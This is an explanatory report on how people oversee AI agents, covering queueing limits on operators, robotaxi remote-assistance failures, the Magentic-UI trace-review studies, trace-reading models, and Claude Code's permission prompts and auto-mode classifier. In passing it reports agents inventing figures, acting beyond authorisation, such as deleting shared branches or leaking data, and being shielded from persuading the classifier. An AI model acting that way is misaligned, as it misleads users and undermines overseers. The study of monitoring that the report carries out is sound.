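Agents' requests do not arrive at even intervals. Several may come within a minute and then none for half an hour, so some will wait even if the operator has enough time overall. Queueing theory gives the average delay. The simplest model has one person who answers requests in order, requests that arrive at random and independently of each other, and reviews whose length varies randomly around an average. If she can complete μ reviews an hour and λ requests arrive each hour, then:

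average time from request to decision = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

At 4 minutes a review, the organiser can complete 15 an hour if she does nothing else. If 12 requests arrive an hour, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(15 − 12) of an hour, or 20 minutes, including 16 minutes of waiting before the review starts.

| Requests an hour | Time the operator is busy | Average time from request to decision |
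|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes |
| 9 | 60% | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |
| 15 or more | All of it | Keeps growing |

Increasing the rate from 12 requests an hour to 14 triples the delay. An operator who is busy 93% of the time has almost no spare time to clear a backlog, so the next cluster of requests arrives before she has finished the last one. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent will wait.

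Some of the delay comes from the uneven length of reviews, because one request that needs a long investigation holds up every request behind it. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, requests arriving at 12 an hour would wait an average of 12 minutes for a decision instead of 20.

The formula fits a person who takes requests from a large fleet. With only a few agents, the queue partly limits itself, because an agent that is waiting usually makes no new requests. Suppose six agents each work for a random time averaging 20 minutes and then need a review averaging 4 minutes. The model for a small, fixed group gives about 12 requests an hour and an average of 10 minutes from request to decision. On average, about two of the six agents are stopped, so the organiser gets the work of about four.

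She can answer urgent requests first instead of in order of arrival. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that a system becomes less effective, and may fail catastrophically, when its operator attends to high-priority tasks too late. But answering an urgent request first makes the others wait longer, and it does not reduce the total time she needs.

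### Driverless cars that call for help

Driverless taxi companies face the same staffing problem. Their cars drive themselves and contact a person when they meet something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about this practice in February 2026. Senator Markey's office (2026) described the results as a patchwork of safety practices and criticised the companies' lack of transparency.

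The clearest staffing figures come from Waymo (2026), which had about 70 human remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person on duty. This ratio only roughly indicates fan-out, because some vehicles will be parked or charging, and the 70 agents include a team that handles collisions and other emergencies. In its letter to Markey, Waymo withheld its actual ratio of operators to vehicles and the frequency of requests as confidential business information.

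Short interactions help explain the high ratio. Waymo told Markey that a typical interaction lasts only seconds, after which the person returns to a pool and takes a request from another car. If each interaction took 30 seconds, a car would have to run for 21 minutes between requests for an operator to reach a fan-out of 43. At 4 minutes each, it would have to run for 2 hours and 48 minutes. Waymo also reported that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone answers.

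The car usually contacts the operator first. Waymo's staff do not watch cars in case something goes wrong. Tesla reported that its operators monitor a queue of help requests from cars or riders and connect to a vehicle only when software assigns them to it. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

Operators see the current scene and the car's planned next step. When a Motional car needs help, it stops and sends the operator a description of its situation and a proposed plan. The operator can approve the plan or choose another path. Motional's staff can also access the car's exterior cameras and sensors. Zoox's tool shows operators what the driving system detects, both visually and by sound, and what it plans to do. Both companies also keep logs that they can use for later reviews and audits. This is similar to giving an AI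 agent's supervisor a screen for reviewing decisions in progress and keeping the agent's trace for investigations.

The companies try not to depend on a quick answer. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires that a truck remain safe if nobody responds, for example by leaving the motorway and stopping. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. The organiser could similarly make new runs wait when too many requests are pending.

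A calculation of fan-out can count a quick answer to a narrow question as a successful interaction even when the answer is wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, records that no crash occurred and that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

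### When the whole fleet calls at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused its service in the area.

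The company had adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. The number of requests grew with the fleet and the size of the outage, but the staff could answer only a limited number at a time. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption did not appear to be a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". Cummings, now at George Mason University, said that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

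Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, also pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, an operator may have to move certain cars first, which is hard if the system presents each car as a separate request. A queue view of AI agents could have the same problem if two agents were each waiting for the other to finish with a file.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so its value depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes.

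### Where the model fails for AI agents

Fan-out assumes that the operator knows roughly how long a machine can run unattended. A drone operator can get some idea from the planned route, but the organiser had no way of knowing that the venue run would need her after 25 minutes. Neglect time can also end before the agent asks for anything. The agent asked for permission at 9.27, but it had taken venue B's price from an old brochure at 9.14. If using that price already put its work below an acceptable standard, its neglect time was 12 minutes, and it spent the next 13 relying on a doubtful price.

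A company with thousands of similar runs could estimate neglect time from its records. For a mix of different tasks, it could add up the attention each one needs. Suppose the venue run needs 4 minutes of the organiser's attention after every 20 minutes of work, the contact run needs 2 minutes after every 38, and the programme and the invoices each need a 15-minute review after 45 minutes. These four tasks would take up 17%, 5%, 25% and 25% of her time, or 72% in total, which is slightly above the 70% limit. For a new kind of task, however, she would have to guess the figures, and a change to the underlying model could make old records misleading.

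Silent defects, meaning errors that no available check or warning reveals, never enter the queue. Similarly, a car that misreads a scene with high confidence won't request remote assistance. An agent's error may go unnoticed until somebody uses the faulty result. As that delay grows, the revised formula gives a fan-out close to 1. This may overstate the operator's capacity, because she may be unable to catch such an error even if she watches a single agent all day.

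The formula can also give too low a number. A drone burns fuel while it waits and a stopped car blocks a street, but an agent cleaning up contacts can often wait overnight without harm. If the organiser has no deadline, she can run more agents than the formula suggests and accept that some will be idle.

Finally, the queueing formula assumes that requests are independent, but agents often share a model, a password or a website. If ten agents lose access to the same mail account, ten requests may arrive at once. At 4 minutes each, the operator answers the last one after 40 minutes, and the average wait for a decision is 22 minutes, even if she was idle when they arrived. She could deal with all ten together if the display showed that they had the same cause. But if the agents share a mistaken assumption, they may all make the same error without sending her any requests.

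## Checking finished work by reading its trace: the Magentic-UI studies

When an agent makes an error without sending a request or triggering a warning, the operator can still find it by reviewing the finished work. Two of the organiser's four runs are waiting for that review, and most agent products would give her a trace to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors by reading a trace. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

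The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. One panel holds the text trace, which lists the task, the agent's plan and each action, with a summary for each group of actions. The other panel shows the browser live and keeps screenshots for later. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The trace ends with a "Final Answer" that sums up the process and gives the result. Users can also edit the plan, take over the browser, chat with the agent, and approve or refuse actions that it cannot undo.

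### Errors that got past the standard trace

In the opening study, each person ran three set tasks at the same time, much as the organiser does. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, the results were:

| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 8 | – | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 1 | 4 | 5 |
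| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 |

The aquarium question concerned a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, who would visit four times a year. In six of the attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. The ten wrong answers therefore include errors that people noticed but could not correct, as well as errors they missed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two people discovered this assumption, one through a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

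The one failure in the pizza task is the most instructive for display designers. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way. The participant could have caught the error by looking at the cart, because the browser was on the same screen as the log.

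Few participants read the trace all the way through. Several read the final answer and looked further only if something in it seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but trusted the result anyway. Nine of the 12 complained that the text, plans or screenshots were long or repetitive. Eight of the 12 wanted to leave the agent alone. Length and repetition matter more for people who do this, because they come back to a long record of events they did not watch.

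Some of the disagreement was about what counted as an error. A participant who received five of six tuna recipes thought that five was probably good enough. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. A display could have shown them that the agent had made a choice, though not which calculation was right.

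### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries and illustrated all of them with the aquarium question.

- The Flowchart shows the main actions as boxes joined by arrows, so a reader can follow the agent from looking up prices to subtracting one total from another.
- The Citation design explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots, like the references in an encyclopedia article.
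- The Specification leaves the order of events aside. It lists the requirements that the answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent has met, and then the assumptions that the agent made along the way.

A designer can write down the requirements before the run starts. If someone asks for the price of a Friday train ticket, the search has to cover Friday trains. Assumptions are harder to predict because the agent makes them when it faces a choice the request did not mention, such as whether a family wants a museum membership that includes guests.

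A Specification for the organiser's venue run might look like this:

| Item | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Three venues in the spreadsheet | Requirement | Met |
| Each costs less than £6,000 | Requirement | Met |
| Each has room for 80 people | Requirement | Unknown |
| Each is free on 14 May | Requirement | Unknown |
| Venue B still charges its 2024 price | Assumption | |

The main events in that run's trace include nothing about capacity or dates. A reader can easily miss this gap in the trace, which has no entry for a step the agent never took, but the list makes it visible. The list also shows how a tick can mislead, since the one beside the £6,000 limit depends on the assumption in the bottom row.

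Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the three summary designs to judge finished answers to questions such as which gyms near a New York park offered classes before 7am. They could also open the original trace. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Design | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6 min 31 s |
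| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8 min 45 s |

The ranking is suggestive at best. Each design had its own questions, so the Specification's errors may have been easier to spot. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, which the researchers counted as correct for both wrong answers in the Citation design but for only one of the two in each other design. The times include thinking aloud and typing reasons.

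People using the Specification also went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation design. Some of the Specification's advantage may have come from this reading and the extra two minutes. If so, the list helped because it led people to check the evidence, and an operator in a hurry would lose much of the benefit.

### Faster checks, but the same number of misses

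The controlled study avoided the problem of unequal questions. The researchers built a new interface that showed requirements and assumptions along with the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked one it had left unresolved, and a red cross marked one it had found evidence against. Clicking an item scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of questions with interfaces, set a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and let participants use the web freely.

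| Measure | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing an error | 3.64 of 7 | 4.82 of 7 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 of 7 | 4.71 of 7 |

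The second and third rows are calculated from the published averages, and they are less encouraging than the first. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, little better than chance, even though they knew their job was to look for errors. The new interface led to two more correct judgements only because participants rejected two fewer right answers.

They did catch errors about 41 seconds sooner with the new interface. An operator using it would check more answers in an hour but miss the same proportion of errors.

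The change in confidence may be more harmful. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident (3.64) than people who accepted a right one (5.05). An operator could use that doubt, for example by setting aside any result she felt unsure about. With the new interface, people were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) as in the right ones (4.71).

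These figures come from a few dozen judgements, so they are imprecise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. Confidence on missed errors rose by 1.18 points and the spread was about 1.35, which gives a g of 0.85 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

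| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study does not prove that the interface is useless for finding errors. The interval for time also includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it.

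The researchers prepared the ticks, highlights and lists by hand, following the agent's own account. When the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. This made the agent's mistakes look more authoritative, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A working product would have to generate the lists automatically, which could add new mistakes. It could also improve on the experiment by having a separate program check each requirement against the web page and show a tick only when the page supported it.

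The setting may have affected the results in other ways. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which could have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Busy people might do worse with either the standard trace or the new one.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

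When participants in the summary study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Another thought it logical that the agent had visited the website and its staff directory. The process often was reasonable. Looking up the prices of tickets and passes, multiplying and subtracting is a sensible way to answer the aquarium question, even when one of the prices is a guess.

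Capable agents usually produce sensible plans whether the run succeeds or fails, so a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. The Flowchart emphasized the plan and hid the details of each step, which may be why its users caught the fewest errors. People also accepted answers because they could see relevant screenshots, without opening all of them or checking that they supported the claim. In the controlled study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

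Some errors were omissions, which are harder still to find in a record of actions. The agent answered that no gym near the New York park offered early classes, when three did, and that no film with the actress Isabelle Adjani met a set of conditions, when one did. To catch such an error, a reader has to think of a place where the agent did not look. Participants knew this was a weakness. One participant could check particular facts but had to trust that the search had been complete. Others wanted to see which sources the agent had ignored and what it had looked for and not found.

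Removing the process and showing only the outcome confused people. One participant found the context in the Specification "very torn apart", and another did not know how to fit its separate items into a decision. The order of steps is useful because a reader who sees an agent open the wrong page at the second step knows to doubt everything that follows, whereas a list of requirements may show only that one item failed. Participants also used the process to find real errors. One saw that the agent had never read the reviews it needed to check whether the reviewers had children.

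Making people think a case through for themselves first, which Sterz and colleagues offer as a partial remedy for anchoring, might also help here. The Magentic-UI studies did not test this, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest further research on such "cognitive forcing".

### The case for keeping the transcript

Participants in the summary study ranked Magentic-UI's full trace last of the four displays, on average, for overall preference. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support validation, the full trace came first, with an average rank of 2.00 compared with 2.25 for the Specification. The lead is small, since three of the eight put the full trace first, three chose the Specification and two the Citation design. These rankings are also only opinions about which display would help, and the controlled study shows how much confidence can differ from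 accuracy.

Participants' behaviour is better evidence. Everybody in the controlled study used the text trace at some point, even when the requirements and assumptions were shown beside it, while most ignored the short summary of the agent's path. Two participants worried that a very short list of assumptions meant something was missing. They couldn't tell from the list itself, but a reader who doubts a summary that looks too neat can check the trace.

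Three participants in the controlled study wanted to ask the agent directly about its justifications, and three in the summary study thought that searching the trace in ordinary language could help. For the organiser, asking "where did the price for venue B come from?" would be much quicker than scrolling. A fourth participant objected that such questions would add another layer of ambiguity. The reply would also be another account of the agent's work by the agent itself, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note earlier findings that models' explanations may not match the process that produced an answer. A chat reply that linked to the brochure would be more useful than one that gave a reason, because the organiser could read the date herself.

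The argument for transcripts therefore supports keeping the trace available more than it supports making the trace the first thing an operator sees. Participants wanted an overview from which they could open the details, which is also how ISA arranges control-room displays.

### Can a model read the trace instead?

If traces are too long for people to read, a language model could read them and report the errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of this idea. It used 148 traces of agents doing web research or repairing software. People with debugging experience marked 841 errors in them, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. At that speed the organiser would need more than two hours for her four runs, though marking every error takes longer than deciding whether to accept a result.

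The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on a measure that required both the right location and the right type of error. It scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces, which were longer. Three of the models could not process all of the software traces. Across the models, scores fell as the traces got longer.

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same traces. When it read each trace in one go, it scored 14.6% on the research traces and 1.4% on the software ones. When it judged each step separately and then checked the whole run for problems such as repeated searches, it scored 61.6% and 63.8%.

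One of their examples shows why a run needs to be judged both step by step and as a whole. An agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and made them up. Judging the steps separately revealed a badly formed command and the invented figures. Judging the whole run revealed that the agent had searched poorly and had not changed its approach after repeated errors. A person might also work in two stages, checking one requirement at a time and then asking whether the agent had looked in enough places.

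The improvement is large, but the score measures only the share of the model's reported errors that match a human label, not how many errors the model missed. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which has a commercial interest in evaluation tools. They also found faults in TRAIL's labels. When a model wrote a malformed command, annotators sometimes marked the step where the model wrote it and sometimes the step where the tool rejected it. Part of any score on TRAIL therefore depends on guessing which step the annotator happened to mark.

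### False alarms from a model that reads traces

An operator may first want something simpler from a model: a warning that a run has failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but flagged only 32% of the failures.

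About half of the software runs in this test had failed. Failures are often rarer in practice, and then false alarms take over. Suppose that the organiser's company has 100 finished runs, of which 10 have failed, and that the models perform as they did in the test. The published rates imply roughly these results:

| Model | Failed runs flagged, of 10 | Successful runs flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
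| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 15 |

With GPT-5.5, she would review 57 runs to find 8 failures. With Claude Opus 4.6, she would review 18 runs, find 3 failures and miss the other 7. Plant operators learned to ignore alarms that were usually unimportant, and she would probably learn to ignore these too. The models did better on tasks in a computer terminal, where GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the failures. But three-quarters of the terminal runs had failed, so that test provides less evidence of how it would treat successful runs.

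A model could also save her time by pointing to where a run went wrong. In the same tests, the best model identified the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. On scientific analyses, which averaged only ten steps, the best model reached 63.2%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found that length made the task harder, with models' success at finding the first error dropping by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. Models commonly missed small factual errors buried in long text, and the people in the Magentic-UI studies missed the same kind of error.

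Training a model to read traces may help more than using a larger one. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on traces with labelled mistakes, and report that it located failures better than the much larger general models. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks. The preprint still has placeholders for some of its analyses. A company with thousands of similar runs could label some of them and train a similar model, but the organiser has only one venue search.

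### The first mistake and the step that mattered

The first mistake in a trace may not be the one that ruined the run. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, point out that failed runs often contain several errors, and that the agent repairs some of them while others do no harm. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to measure which step mattered. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in its own failed run and counted how often it went on to succeed. For each step:

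loss = chance of success before the step − chance of success after it

If the agent succeeds in 12 of 16 restarts from just before a step (75%) and in 4 of 16 from just after it (25%), the loss at that step is 50 percentage points.

Four models then read 47 failed runs and tried to name the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. At about two-thirds of the steps they named, its chance had not measurably fallen. People may not be much better at this. A human annotator labelled some of the same runs, and researchers tested 10 of the labelled steps and found no drop in the agent's chances at 5 of them. Restarting the agent at the point where its measured chances had collapsed raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, but restarting it where a model had placed the mistake brought no improvement.

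The method is a research tool. It took an average of 331 restarts per run, and it requires an automatic test of success and an environment that the researchers can reset exactly. The organiser has no automatic test for a good shortlist and cannot undo the emails that each restart might send to venue B.

In the same study, two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Most of these reports were probably false alarms. An agent can make a real mistake and still succeed, but the human annotator, following the same definition, found a mistake in only one of the ten runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 found none. Ten runs of one coding agent are too few to rank the models, but they give no sign that newer models have stopped raising false alarms.

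*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which GPT-6 Astra located errors in written reasoning and GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed 42 of a sample of 48. However, the traces contained reasoning about set problems, not the actions of an agent. Shen and colleagues also found that these two models chose the same step in 52 of 57 runs, which weakens the confirmation because one will tend to agree with the other whether or not it is right. A product that uses one model to check another should choose them from different families, and its designers should compare both with human judgements.

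For now, the organiser can use a model's guess to choose where to start reading. GPT-5.5's guess was within three steps of the first mistake in about half of the failed software runs, which averaged 28 steps. Reading the seven steps around the guess takes less time than reading all 28, but in the other half of the runs she would be reading the wrong part. Only she can decide whether five recipes out of six are enough, or say which day's aquarium price she had in mind. To decide whether to accept the conference programme, she needs to know whether it matches the speakers' emails, not which step went wrong.

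## Approving actions one at a time: permission prompts in Claude Code

Reviewing a finished trace is too late to prevent an irreversible action. Once the agent has emailed venue B, the organiser can only send a second email. Many agents therefore ask for permission before taking such an action. Some of the most detailed public data on how people respond to these requests is about Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic.

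### What a permission prompt shows

Claude Code's Manual mode requires the developer's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. The permission prompt shows the proposed command or edit. The developer can approve it once, approve it and turn off similar prompts, or refuse.

The model writes a tool call, the software runs it, and the result becomes the next entry in the transcript. A permission check has to come between the call and the result, so the simplest place for the prompt is the bottom of the conversation. The developer can scroll up for context, but she gets requests in whatever order the agent reaches them, one session at a time, and a dangerous request can look much like a harmless one.

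She may also be unable to tell much about a command's effect from reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains. In 80, the actions ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session.

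A prompt like this for the venue run would show the organiser the text of the email, but not that venue B's price came from a 2024 brochure.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because a perfectly careful person would approve 98% of requests if only 2% deserved refusal.

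Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

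Claude Code also asks users to approve plans. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans.

A plan arrives before the work starts, describes many actions together, and is easy to change. Users who object can choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change, or open the plan in a text editor and revise it. Many of the rejections are probably requests for revision, so the 39% does not measure how many errors people catch. It does suggest that people engage more when they can judge a proposal and improve it.

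Approving a plan cannot replace checking later actions, because the agent may depart from the plan. The organiser would have approved a plan to look up three venues' prices, and the trouble began only when a web page failed to load. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

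### One dangerous command in each session

To find out how often people approve a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those made in auto mode, where a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user.

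The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but people refused only 5.2% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. A person who carefully examined a few selected cases, instead of answering every prompt as it comes, might add more.

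The results also provide evidence of approval fatigue. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue also doesn't explain all the missed commands, since people approved about five in six of them even early on.

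Anthropic commissioned this test of its own product and published a summary when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no stake in the code. Developers whose own databases were at risk might read the prompts more carefully, although months of harmless prompts might make them less careful. The test also used only one prompt design, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The 13.6% therefore applies to these testers and this prompt design, and does not establish a general limit on human review.

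### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier first. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The prototype checklist in the Magentic-UI studies lacked this protection, since its items were ticked off based on the agent's own account.

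The classifier compares the action with more than 20 rules about harm, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Authorisation has to be specific. A request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code) does not authorise the agent to delete the copies that colleagues share.

Each check has up to two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and the classifier reasons through only the actions the filter flags. Anthropic tested these checks on its employees' ordinary use, on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

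| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier after outside testing by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The classifier's miss rate on deliberately difficult artificial tests fell from 12% to 7%.

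In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user is well placed to say whether she consented, because she knows what she meant.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. She can also open a list of recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one. By the time a prompt reaches her, the agent has been blocked repeatedly and she has probably stopped following its work, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions, so she has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding early.

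### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

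Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. If other users do the same, the manual group will include the most dangerous work, which will make manual approval look worse.

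The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement gives no flagging rates. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto sessions, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear from these figures. Auto sessions may also contain more actions, which would make a comparison per session unfair to auto mode. Only a trial that randomly assigned similar work to each mode could settle the question.

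### What independent researchers have found

No one appears to have independently replicated the 1,053-person test. The nearest comparison is Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved actions one at a time, another relied on automated review, and the third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

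The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the seven unwanted actions than approving each action individually, and 14.5 points fewer than automated review. Yan's counts imply that the rules blocked about 40%, automated review about 54% and individual approval about 60%. The difference between automated review and individual approval could be due to chance, and Yan's automated reviewer was not Anthropic's classifier. Still, the people who approved each action did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

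One likely explanation is that unwanted actions were common in Yan's study, so participants had more reason to expect them. In Anthropic's test, a single dangerous prompt appeared among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work. Yan's participants also judged everyday actions described in plain language and answered at most 18 prompts.

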